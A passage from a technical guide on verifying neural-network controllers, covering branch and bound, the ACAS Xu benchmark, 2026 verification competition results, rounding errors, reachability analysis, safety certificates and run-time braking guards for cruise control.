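Straight-line bounds are often too loose for a real network. The four-neuron cruise control never accelerates at distances from 40 to 50 m, where its highest command is exactly 0, at 50 m. But interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 24 m/s², and straight lines with the best slopes still give 3.2 m/s², so neither method can prove that it never accelerates there.

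In branch and bound, the verifier cuts the set of inputs in half and computes such a bound on the network's output for each half. It discards any piece for which the bound proves the limit, and cuts the others again.

| Distances | Upper bound on acceleration (m/s²) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 m | 3.2 | Split |
| 40 to 45 m | −0.5 | Proved |
| 45 to 50 m | 0.8 | Split |
| 45 to 47.5 m | −0.4 | Proved |
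| 47.5 to 50 m | 0 | Proved |

The bounds improve because more neurons are definitely on or definitely off within a smaller piece, and the verifier needs no approximation for those.

If there are several inputs, the verifier must also choose which one to cut. One common rule multiplies each input's range by its coefficient in the linear bound and cuts the input with the largest result. Suppose the distance varies by 21 m with a coefficient of 0.1, and the car's own speed varies by 0.2 m/s with a coefficient of 1.4. The products are 2.1 and 0.28, so the verifier cuts the distance. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of the resulting pieces at once.

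Cutting input ranges works poorly for a camera image, which gives the network thousands of inputs. Verifiers can instead split on a neuron, assuming it is on in one branch and off in the other. The "beta" part of alpha-beta-CROWN builds these assumptions into the bounds.

For control problems, the program typically works in three stages:

1. It runs an attack search and stops if it finds a counterexample.
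2. It calculates bounds for the whole set of inputs and stops if they prove the limit.
3. It uses branch and bound until it has a proof, a counterexample or no time left.

### Why no known method is always fast

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that answering such queries for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can find one, or rule one out, quickly in every case.

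Their proof turns a well-known kind of logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose yes or no for each letter so that every condition is true. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, one neuron can evaluate a condition:

result = 1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

Each condition's result is 1 if at least one of its parts is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results, and the verifier must determine whether the total can equal the number of conditions. Extra neurons can exclude values between 0 and 1. For example, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no one has found a method that does, despite decades of work.

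In the worst case, a verifier has to consider every combination of on and off neurons. With 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Most practical queries are far easier. Katz and colleagues found that they could often resolve a query by trying both states for about 10% of the neurons, without doing the same for the rest.

### Ten properties of an aircraft adviser

Researchers have long used the networks that Katz and colleagues tested as a benchmark. These networks were an early prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the best advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with 45 trained networks that together need less than 3 MB.

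Each network has 300 hidden neurons and takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system advises the option with the lowest score. Developers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this couldn't rule out faults at inputs between those tested.

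Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, including the following.

| Property | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | Proved for 41 networks in 110 hours; 4 ran out of time |
| If the other aircraft is close and approaching head-on, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks in 8 hours |
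| If the other aircraft is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network in 50 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Ran out of time on 1 network |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample for 1 network in 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row showed a real disagreement with the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining.

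On eight simpler queries with a four-hour limit each, two leading general-purpose solvers answered none, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

These proofs can be narrower than their descriptions suggest. The head-on property covers only distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds, the gap between them shrinks by 300 feet in about 0.15 seconds. The proof does not cover an aircraft 1,400 feet away, so an assessor has to read the numbers in a query as well as its title.

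Katz and colleagues also tested how much the inputs could change without changing the network's advice. At one point, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 in any input would alter the advice, but they found a counterexample at 0.05. An assessor can repeat such queries to narrow down the largest error the network tolerates. Proofs that cover larger changes usually take longer. At another point, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for up to 0.1.

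The current benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 queries. Queries originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The time limit is now 116 seconds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools answered all 186 queries within that limit, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Faster hardware explains some of this progress, but better bounds and splitting also matter a great deal.

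### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is a yearly contest in which the organisers run every verifier on the same problems, using computers of equal cost. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. Tools earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each incorrect one. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first. It had also won the previous year's contest, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

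The table shows the four highest-placed tools and SuperSimple, which its developer entered as a baseline.

| Tool | Main queries answered (of 3,373) | ACAS Xu queries answered (of 186) | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 3,164 | 186 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 186 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 183 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 92 | 14 |

SuperSimple runs an attack search and calculates bounds, but never splits. It answered only about half of the ACAS Xu queries, so the rest needed splitting. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, and it came second with no incorrect results.

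The number of neurons or weights is a poor guide to how hard a query will be. One image network in the contest has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, yet Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 queries about it, 15 of them in less than 30 seconds each. In some of these queries, only a few pixels can change, which can leave most neurons definitely on or off. A program called Relusplitter makes networks harder to verify by rewriting them so that more neurons are undecided but the outputs stay the same. An assessor should therefore ask the developer to try some queries early, while the developer can still choose a network that is easier to verify.

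### Queries that run out of time

Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make proofs easier, then ran 10,000 queries on each with alpha-beta-CROWN. Each query tested whether small changes to a test image's pixels could change the classifier's answer. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 reached the 1,000-second limit without a result. Those queries alone used about 35 days of computing.

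On average, 5% of the queries ran out of time, but the rate varied widely between networks. For one network, it was 14%. That network classified 85% of the test images correctly, but alpha-beta-CROWN could prove that the answer was stable for only 60%. The images measured 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels, far smaller than those from a car's camera.

The contest's results were even worse for traffic-sign networks. To save memory, these networks use only +1 or −1 for their weights and internal values, which many verifiers have difficulty handling. In 45 queries about limited changes to an image of a sign, alpha-beta-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the queries.

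If a query runs out of time, the assessor still does not know whether the network is safe. The assessor may get a proof by checking a smaller set of inputs, but that proof does not cover the situations left out.

### When the verifier is wrong

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is much harder to notice, because the verifier reports only that no counterexample exists. A method is sound if it never gives this result when a counterexample does exist, but the program that implements a sound method can still contain a bug.

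Researchers look for such bugs with queries whose answers they already know. The SAT ReLU benchmark converts logic puzzles of the kind used in the NP-completeness proof into networks, 50 from puzzles with a solution and 50 from puzzles without one. In the 2026 contest, SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect results on the benchmark, and another tool, CORA, gave one.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) hides counterexamples more deliberately. It contains 26 networks trained to give wrong answers at 206 chosen inputs and correct, stable answers almost everywhere else, so an ordinary attack search would probably miss the faults. Every query from this benchmark in the 2025 contest had a counterexample, so a verdict of "safe" probably indicated a bug. In the 2026 version, NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results and alpha-beta-CROWN gave its only incorrect result. The contest also counts a missing or invalid counterexample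 as incorrect, so not all of these were false proofs.

Contest scores can also make a tool look more reliable than it is. SobolBox, for example, tries many inputs and reports "safe" if the outputs it finds stay within the limit. Its developer says this is not a proof, but the tool received no penalty for reporting "safe" on 115 ACAS Xu queries because all of those verdicts happened to be right.

A tool named ACT reported "safe" on all 200 queries about vision transformers, a type of image network, in less than 1.5 seconds per query. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved safety in 123 of them, with a limit of 100 seconds each. ACT received full marks because no other tool found a counterexample. However, the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which an attack search succeeded, so a program that always answered "safe" would have received the same score. ACT may use a much better method, but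 this benchmark cannot confirm it.

An assessor should run a second, independently written verifier and include some queries with known faults. A stronger remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof, so that a much smaller program can check every step. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal of the contest.

### Exact arithmetic and real computers

A correct proof may not exactly describe the network in the car, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, a common choice for networks, a number has only about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, but if the computer subtracts before adding the 1, the answer is 1. The order of additions can depend on the processor and the software library, so the same weights can give different outputs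 on different machines.

The verifier's own calculations may also contain rounding errors. Katz and colleagues regularly measured the accumulated error in Reluplex and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) later demonstrated the problem by presenting inputs that contradicted two verifiers' results.

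In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited rounding to build networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. A dishonest supplier could use the same method to deliver a controller that passes verification on the assessor's computer but behaves differently on the car's chip.

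Rounding also makes it hard to say what counts as a counterexample. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the limit only when a small tolerance was allowed. One tool could therefore correctly prove the original limit while another found a counterexample that was valid only with the tolerance, and both could count as right.

Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must lie exactly within the stated set. The organisers then run the network on it with fixed versions of the software. If the output clearly breaks the limit, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output breaks the limit only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points, but tools that reported a proof lose none. In 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, alpha-beta-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported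 17 counterexamples. Because 34 and 17 add up to more than 50, at least one query received both a proof and a counterexample. None of these tools lost points, which suggests that the output in that case broke the limit only with the allowed error.

An assessor can allow for ordinary rounding by proving a stricter limit than necessary, such as a command below −0.01 m/s² instead of 0. This margin does not protect against a network built to amplify rounding errors. To rule that out, the verifier would have to account for the arithmetic of the actual chip, which Szász and colleagues argue takes much more computation.

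### Deciding what to prove

A verifier can check only the properties people write down, and they can write the wrong ones. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and slow. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 networks. The networks later turned out to strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The researchers judged this acceptable, so the fault was in the property.

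Some useful queries compare two outputs, so the assessor doesn't need to know in advance what the right output is. For a cruise control, the assessor could check whether a longer distance ever produces a lower command when everything else stays the same. The four-neuron network fails this test because it brakes suddenly at 48 m, which a verifier could find even if nobody suspected a fault there. With a similar query, the assessor could check how far a retrained network's commands can differ from those of the previous version. The contest's new file format supports queries about several networks at once, but each extra network adds neurons and makes the proof harder.

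Camera images pose a more basic problem. An assessor can write "distance from 40 to 50 m" as two numbers, but nobody can write the set of all images that contain a pedestrian as limits on pixels. Limits set around the pixel values of one photograph cover slightly lighter or darker versions of it, but not an image of the same person a step further to the left.

Researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. One benchmark in the contest calculates how much each pixel can vary when an indoor robot's camera moves. The resulting ranges cover camera movements on the order of 0.01 mm, much smaller than a moving robot's vibrations.

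Another benchmark adds a second network that generates images of a car ahead. Its inputs are a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, so the assessor can again use a small box. In each query, a tool checks whether the network under test estimates a distance close enough to the one used to generate the image. The two leading tools settled 20 of the 21 queries, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. The proofs cover every image that the generator can make from inputs in the box, but a real road may look different from all of them.

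Researchers have to convert text into numbers before they can verify anything about it. One benchmark uses medical questions and sentences that ask whether a chatbot is human. Its designers generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. For each query, a tool must either prove that a small classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box or find a counterexample. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording that the designers did not think of may fall outside the box.

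Proving limits on the output is harder for a robot that follows written instructions, because the words alone may not determine whether an instruction is harmful. For example, whether "Put the bottle on the stove" is dangerous depends on whether the stove is hot and whether the bottle holds water or petrol.

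## Proving limits on controller and plant together

A proof about a network's output covers one decision, but a car can crash even if every decision is the best one available. Suppose a verifier proves that a cruise-control network always brakes at 3 m/s² when the gap is below 100 m. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs 150 m to stop at that rate, so it will still hit a stationary obstacle that its radar first detects at 100 m. The proof has to cover the car's motion as well as the braking command, because the crash happens when the car is going too fast for its radar's range.

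### Following a whole set of states

A simulation follows one starting state. Reachability analysis follows a set of them at once and works out the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can get into. Tools can rarely calculate this set exactly, so they calculate an over-approximation, a simpler set that certainly contains it. They repeat the same steps for every control period:

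1. Take the set of states that the system may be in.
2. Bound the commands the network can give on that set, using bound propagation.
3. Push the states and commands through the plant's equations for one control period.
4. Enclose the result in a simple shape, such as a box.
5. Check whether the system could have entered the unsafe set during the period. If not, start again from the new shape.

The one-neuron cruise control from an earlier section is small enough to do this by hand. Below 60 m, its command is a = 0.1D − 5, where D is the gap. Suppose the lead car holds its speed, the following car is faster by c, and the network decides once a second. Then

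next gap = D − c − a/2
next c = c + a

The gap starts between 54 and 56 m, the closing speed c starts between 0 and 0.5 m/s, and the gap must stay above 48 m for four seconds. On this first box, the command lies between 0.4 and 0.6 m/s². The shortest possible next gap comes from the shortest starting gap, the highest closing speed and the highest command, which give 54 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 53.2 m.

| Time | Gap in the box | Closing speed in the box | Shortest gap that can really occur |
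|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 54 to 56 m | 0 to 0.5 m/s | 54 m |
| 1 s | 53.2 to 55.8 m | 0.4 to 1.1 m/s | 53.3 m |
| 2 s | 51.8 to 55.2 m | 0.7 to 1.7 m/s | 52.2 m |
| 3 s | 49.9 to 54.4 m | 0.9 to 2.2 m/s | 50.9 m |
| 4 s | 47.4 to 53.5 m | 0.9 to 2.6 m/s | 49.4 m |

The last box extends below 48 m, so the proof fails even though the car never gets closer than 49.4 m. This happens because a box does not record which speed goes with which gap. After three seconds, the box includes a gap of 49.9 m with a closing speed of 2.2 m/s. No real run produces that combination, but the next step has to allow for it.

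Splitting the starting set helps here, as it does with a single decision. If we halve both ranges and follow the four smaller boxes separately, the shortest gap in any of them is 48.4 m, which proves that the specification holds. But the proof covers only four seconds, and after five the gap really can shrink to 47.7 m.

### Why "unknown" does not mean unsafe

Enclosing the result in a box at every step can make the computed set grow without limit, a problem called the wrapping effect. This controller makes the gap swing back and forth. If we plot the gap against a suitably scaled speed, the true set of states turns about a centre without growing. But if each step turns a square by 45 degrees and draws a new box around it, the area doubles every time. After ten steps, the box has 1,024 times the area of the true set.

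Smaller steps make the bounding box grow more. Over a quarter turn, its area grows by a factor of 4 in two steps, but by a factor of about 22 in 90 steps. A controller that decides more often may therefore drive better but be harder to verify.

Current tools use shapes that preserve more of the relationship between variables. One kind, the Taylor model, describes each variable as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the remaining error. Errors still accumulate over time. Kresse and colleagues point out that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with switching, so no algorithm can always give an answer.

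A result of "unknown" can mean that the system is unsafe, that the over-approximation was too loose or that the tool ran out of time. The assessor should then split the starting set, try a shorter period and use another tool before drawing a conclusion about the controller.

### The 2026 competition results

The ARCH competition, which supplies the cruise-control benchmark, compares tools for this kind of proof. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 benchmarks, all on the same hardware. The table shows results for three of the tools on some of the most informative problems.

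| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Proved in 3.2 s | Proved in 2.9 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | Proved in 2.3 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 3,466 s | Unknown |
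| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Unknown | Proved in 67 s | Proved in 825 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

No tool is best on every problem. CORA completed the quadrotor proof about 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach, but could not settle a pendulum problem that the other two tools proved. An assessor who had used only CORA might have blamed the pendulum's controller for that failure.

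The two navigation networks do the same job and are the same size. The developers trained the second on whole sets of inputs instead of single points, and CORA needed less than a hundredth of the time it needed for the first. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the first network and 25 for the second. Developers can therefore make a proof much easier by changing how they train the network. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, run reachability analysis during training to penalise large reachable sets directly. They report experiments on systems with up to 72 dimensions.

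Two problems remain unsolved as stated. In the docking problem, a spacecraft approaches another one and must keep its speed below a limit that becomes lower as the distance shrinks:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

The spacecraft can start 99 m away at 0.396 m/s, where the speed limit is 0.403 m/s, so the margin for over-approximation is less than 0.01 m/s. CORA's simulations looked stable, but the reachable set it computed grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach proved the specification after halving the range of each starting velocity, so its proof covers a quarter of the original starting set.

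The other unsolved problem is a cart that balances a pole, with 50 control decisions a second for ten seconds. Only CORA proved anything about it, and only after cutting each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its original width, which left less than 3% of the volume. JuliaReach's fallback on the quadrotor cut six ranges to a hundredth each, leaving a trillionth of the volume. A result reported as "verified for a smaller initial set" may therefore cover almost none of the situations that matter, and the assessor has to work out how much smaller the set is.

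Each network has at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, making it much smaller than some networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. The 12 benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and essentially the same ones were solved. JuliaReach was considerably faster on several benchmarks.

### A violation that is not the network's fault

VerticalCAS, another of the benchmarks, tells a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. In the test, the pilot's aircraft is descending towards another aircraft 129 to 133 feet below. The vertical separation must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. The result depends on the initial rate of descent and which permitted accelerations the pilot chooses.

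| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Violation |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violation | Violation |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violation | Violation |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight results. The second row shows that an assessor of such a system also has to decide how badly a pilot might follow the advice.

The last two rows are little evidence about the networks. The strongest upward acceleration in the benchmark is a third of gravity. If an aircraft descending at 25.5 ft/s applies it immediately at a separation of 129 feet, the separation after two seconds is 99.5 feet under the benchmark's equations. No advice could have prevented this violation. Before asking for a better network, an assessor should check whether any controller could have met the specification from the same starting state.

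### Putting the attacker into the proof

In the cruise-control benchmark, the network always receives the true gap and speeds, so the proof does not cover forged readings. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) account for false information in the proof. They treat the camera, the software that estimates the state, and the controller as one block. The controller acts on the true state x plus an error e within a stated bound, as in an observation attack, but the proof covers every permitted sequence of errors, not just those that a search tries.

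Their method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, works backwards from failure. It gives each state a value, the smallest safety margin that the worst errors can produce in the remaining time. In steps of length δ, the calculation is

value(x, t) = min[ margin(x), min over e of value(next state, t + δ) ]

At the final moment, the value is the margin, such as the distance to the runway's edge. The software then works backward one time step at a time. If a state has a positive value at the start, no permitted sequence of errors can cause a failure from that state.

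Lin and colleagues applied this to an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula sets the steering. They measured the network's errors on simulated images and set the bounds wide enough to cover a chosen share of those errors. Starting on the centreline, the aircraft was provably safe for 20 seconds with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors. With bounds that covered 99.7%, the worst errors could take it off the runway. Changing the two numbers in the steering formula made the aircraft safe at 99.7% too.

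These percentages describe ordinary errors. Someone who paints a false line on the runway may cause an error outside the bounds, which the proof does not cover.

The study's second example is a rover that drives in the dark, where its position error grows with time. Running 10,000 simulations with random errors from each point on a grid of starting states missed many unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation found, because random errors seldom keep pushing in the same harmful direction. In a simplified version with one obstacle, NNV 2.0, a tool that encloses the states in a box at each step, produced sets 1.9 times as large as those from the study's method after half a second and 3.2 times as large after two and a half seconds.

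The greater precision is harder to achieve for systems with more variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has a million points for three variables, but would have 10²⁴ for a 12-variable quadrotor.

### Certificates that cover unlimited time

Step-by-step analysis normally covers a fixed period. A certificate can cover unlimited time by placing a condition on a single step, much as k-induction does for control code. The condition applies to a function chosen for this purpose.

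A barrier function h is zero or positive in the states the system must never leave. For a car behind a lead car at constant speed, we can use

h = D − c²/6

The second term is the distance the car needs to lose its closing speed c at 3 m/s². If h is negative, even full braking comes too late. The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

The closer the car is to the boundary, the more slowly it is allowed to approach, and at the boundary h must not fall at all. Here h changes at a rate of −c(1 + a/3). Suppose α is 0.5 per second and the car is closing at 6 m/s.

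| Gap | h | Command that satisfies the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 24 | Anything up to 3 m/s² |
| 10 m | 4 | −2 m/s² or harder braking |
| 6 m | 0 | Full braking at −3 m/s² |

If a verifier proves that the network's command satisfies this condition for every gap and closing speed with h ≥ 0, a car that starts in that region never leaves it. The proof doesn't need a sequence of growing boxes, but it assumes that the network updates its command continuously. If the network updates only every tenth of a second, the car needs some extra margin.

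A Lyapunov function V shows that the system settles. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and must shrink at every step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(current state)

With κ = 0.1, V falls to at most about 12% of its starting value after 20 steps. Li and colleagues extend this to disturbances. Suppose a disturbance can add at most 2 to V at each step. If V starts at 20, the controller reduces it by at least 2 and the disturbance adds at most 2, so V never rises above 20. The system may not reach the target exactly, but it provably stays near it.

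Verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN accept only boxes of inputs, while the region that a certificate covers usually has a curved edge. Li and colleagues therefore have the verifier check that, for every state in a box, either the certificate's value V is above the region's limit, or V decreases and the next state is still in the box. This turns a statement about unlimited time into an ordinary query about one step.

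The difficulty is finding the function. Researchers often train a second network to serve as h or V, and then have to prove that it meets the condition everywhere. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) reports a test of a learned barrier function without such a proof, used to override unsafe commands in a simulated wheeled robot. Training had enforced the condition only at sampled states, and just 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. An assessor who receives a "neural barrier certificate" should ask whether anyone has verified it. A failed search for a certificate is as inconclusive as an "unknown" from a reachability tool.

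### Controllers that act on camera images

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) derive the possible images from the plant's state, because limits on individual pixels cannot describe all the images of a scene. For a two-part robot arm, they split the picture into the background and the two parts. The joint angles determine how each part turns and moves in the picture, so a range of angles gives a lowest and a highest value for every pixel. A verifier can carry these values through the network to get a range of commands.

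Estornell and colleagues tested this on three simple simulated machines, with colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. The reachable sets remained useful for several time steps and then became looser. For the arm, they loosened faster with the largest images. The researchers suggest that larger images may be harder to bound, or that the network trained on them may behave less predictably.

The proof covers only images that the model can generate. It requires a scene that can be divided into known objects, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real street. The proof would not cover a real image with a sticker on the robot arm or glare on the lens unless the researchers had modelled that effect.

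### A small network that follows a large one

Some robots plan their routes with networks that have millions of parameters, too many for any reachability tool to analyze. Nath and colleagues leave the large network out of the proof. It only proposes a path, and a tracking controller with two layers of eight neurons each steers the robot along it. For one fixed path, a reachability tool can prove that the controller keeps the robot clear of obstacles and brings it to the goal from every state in a starting set, despite any disturbance within a stated bound.

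Before operation, the researchers generate many paths with the planner and keep those for which the proof succeeds. During operation, the robot follows the proven path closest to the planner's new path. In one test, the planner was a general-purpose model that accepts images and text. When the small controller followed the model's paths directly, only 16% of 50 runs were safe. When it followed the proven paths instead, every run from the starting set was provably safe.

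The proof for a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables covered 100 steps, or five seconds, and took 36 minutes. This method works only with small controllers. Larger networks followed the path more accurately, but their calculated reachable sets were bigger. When a planner with 756 neurons was in direct control, the calculated set grew without bound even though the simulated paths stayed close together.

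The study also shows that sampling can reveal little about rare collisions. In one scenario, a million random simulations produced seven collisions. The reachable set overlapped the obstacle, so the calculation showed the risk immediately. The overlap alone would not have proved that a collision was possible, but the seven simulated collisions did.

The tradeoff is that the robot can follow only paths that somebody has checked, and the obstacles must be where they were assumed to be in the proof. If they move, software can compare the stored sets with the new map in about 0.12 seconds, but there may be no proven path left.

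### Repairing a controller that fails

An engineer who finds a fault in a rule-based controller can add a line to fix it. A network is harder to fix. Blocking the last dangerous command may be too late, because the decisive mistake may have happened many steps earlier, and retraining can cause new faults elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues offer a third option, ReachECO, for controllers built as logic circuits.

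Such a circuit divides each sensor reading into a limited number of ranges. The ranges together divide all possible states into cells, and the circuit gives one fixed action in each cell. Developers can still train it much as they would a network. But within a cell there is nothing to bound, because the action is known exactly. ReachECO then works as follows:

1. It runs a reachability analysis until a set of states touches the unsafe set.
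2. It tries other actions in the cell just before that point.
3. If none leads to safety, it goes back another step and looks for an earlier change.
4. It combines the changes from all such failures, since each cell can have only one action.
5. It adds the corrections to the circuit as a patch and repeats the analysis.

The method also records states from which no available action leads to safety, so it does not search them again. The circuit behaves as before outside the patched cells. If the method finishes with a repaired controller, that controller has passed the analysis. Otherwise, the method reports "unknown".

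| Task | Before repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, five controllers | Unsafe | All proved safe for unlimited time, in 19 s on average |
| Spacecraft docking, three controllers | One unsafe in about a quarter of test runs, two with no failures from the starting region | All proved safe until docked, in 15 to 65 minutes |
| Car that steers round two obstacles | No failures in 1,000 runs, but not provable | Proved after changes to 39 cells, in 42 s |

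The cruise-control task is easier than the competition's because the lead car holds its speed and the specification rules out only a collision. The comparison method retrained the same kind of controller on failures that a verifier found. Both this method and ReachECO received a description of the states in which a collision was already unavoidable. Both led to a proof, but retraining changed about 97% of the controller's behaviour, while ReachECO changed about 8%. An assessor can use ReachECO's list of patched cells to focus new tests, but would have to retest almost everything after retraining.

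The docking result covers more than 850 steps and a larger starting region than the competition's. The worst of the three controllers needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. The result shows that a developer who can choose the type of controller may be able to avoid a proof that nobody can complete for an ordinary network. The competition's problem remains unsolved, because it requires a proof for a particular neural network.

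Nobody knows whether the 39 changes in the obstacle task removed a real fault. Simulated cars almost never entered some of the patched cells, so the danger there may have come only from over-approximation. An unnecessary patch does little harm if the car still drives well. Kresse and colleagues have tested the method only on systems with few variables, and the search takes a lot of computation when it has to go back many steps.

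### What every proof takes for granted

All these proofs depend on the plant's equations. In the hand calculation above, the four smaller boxes left 0.4 m to spare. If the road slopes downhill by 1%, gravity adds about 0.1 m/s² to the car's acceleration, and after four seconds the gap is 0.7 m shorter than the equations predict. The proof no longer holds, although this car would still be more than 48 m from its leader. An engineer who thinks to include the slope can add it to the equations as a disturbance of up to 0.1 m/s² and repeat the proof.

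The model also includes assumptions about timing. The competition's fourth tool, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously, but in the benchmarks the network acts at fixed intervals. Immrax found a violation on a pendulum that the other three tools proved safe. Both results can be correct because they describe different systems. The assessor has to find out which system matches the installed machine.

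The proofs also assume that every disturbance stays within its bound and that the system starts inside the stated set. Nath and colleagues take the disturbance bound as known in advance. Engineers can estimate a bound for wind or sensor noise from measurements, but an attacker may exceed it, so a proof that assumes a small error bound also needs message authentication or a plausibility check to support that assumption.

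Finally, the proof applies only if the machine runs the same network that was verified. Altered weights, a memory fault or a routine update can make the two networks differ. After an update, the assessor has to run the proof again. This takes a few seconds for the cruise-control benchmark, but a small change in the weights can turn a proof that took an hour into one that never finishes.

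## Limiting the controller while it runs

Engineers can also check each of the network's commands just before it reaches the motors or brakes, without proving anything about the network itself. A run-time guard, which is a separate and simpler component, makes this check and replaces any command that fails. The assessor then has to understand the guard, which may be only a few lines of code, but doesn't need to understand the network.

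*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Even if nobody can verify a fast sorting program, a simple check can confirm that its output is in order. If the check fails or the program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. A controller's command is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether it is right, but the guard only has to check whether a trusted controller could still recover the machine after the command is carried out.

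### A braking guard for the cruise control

In the cruise-control car, full braking can serve as the trusted controller. The guard allows a command only if braking fully afterwards would still avoid a collision. A car with speed v and braking rate b needs v²/2b metres to stop. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s and the lead car at 20 m/s, both can brake at 6 m/s², and the brakes respond at once. The gap must then be at least

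30²/12 − 20²/12 = 75 − 33.3 = 41.7 m

The network's next command lasts 0.1 seconds, and the lead car may start braking at full force in that time. The gap the guard requires therefore depends on the command.

| Command for the next 0.1 s | Smallest gap at which it is safe |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 45.7 m |
| Hold speed | 44.7 m |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 43.2 m |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 41.7 m |

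The guard calculates these figures from the gap and the two speeds, without any information about the network, so they stay valid if the developer retrains the network or an attacker replaces its weights.

A guard that only compared the present gap with 41.7 m would switch too late. At 42 m it would let the network accelerate the car at 2 m/s², and a tenth of a second later the car would be 3.7 m short of the distance it needs. An assessor can find this fault by starting simulations just inside the guard's limit and giving the worst possible command. The guard can avoid this fault by checking the predicted next state instead of the current one and accounting for every delay. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car needs about 9 m more.

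### What replaces a rejected command

Suppose the gap is 44 m and the network commands the car to hold its speed, which requires a gap of 44.7 m. The three most common kinds of guard would each send a different command.

| Guard | Response | Command sent |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Hands control to a trusted controller | −6 m/s² |
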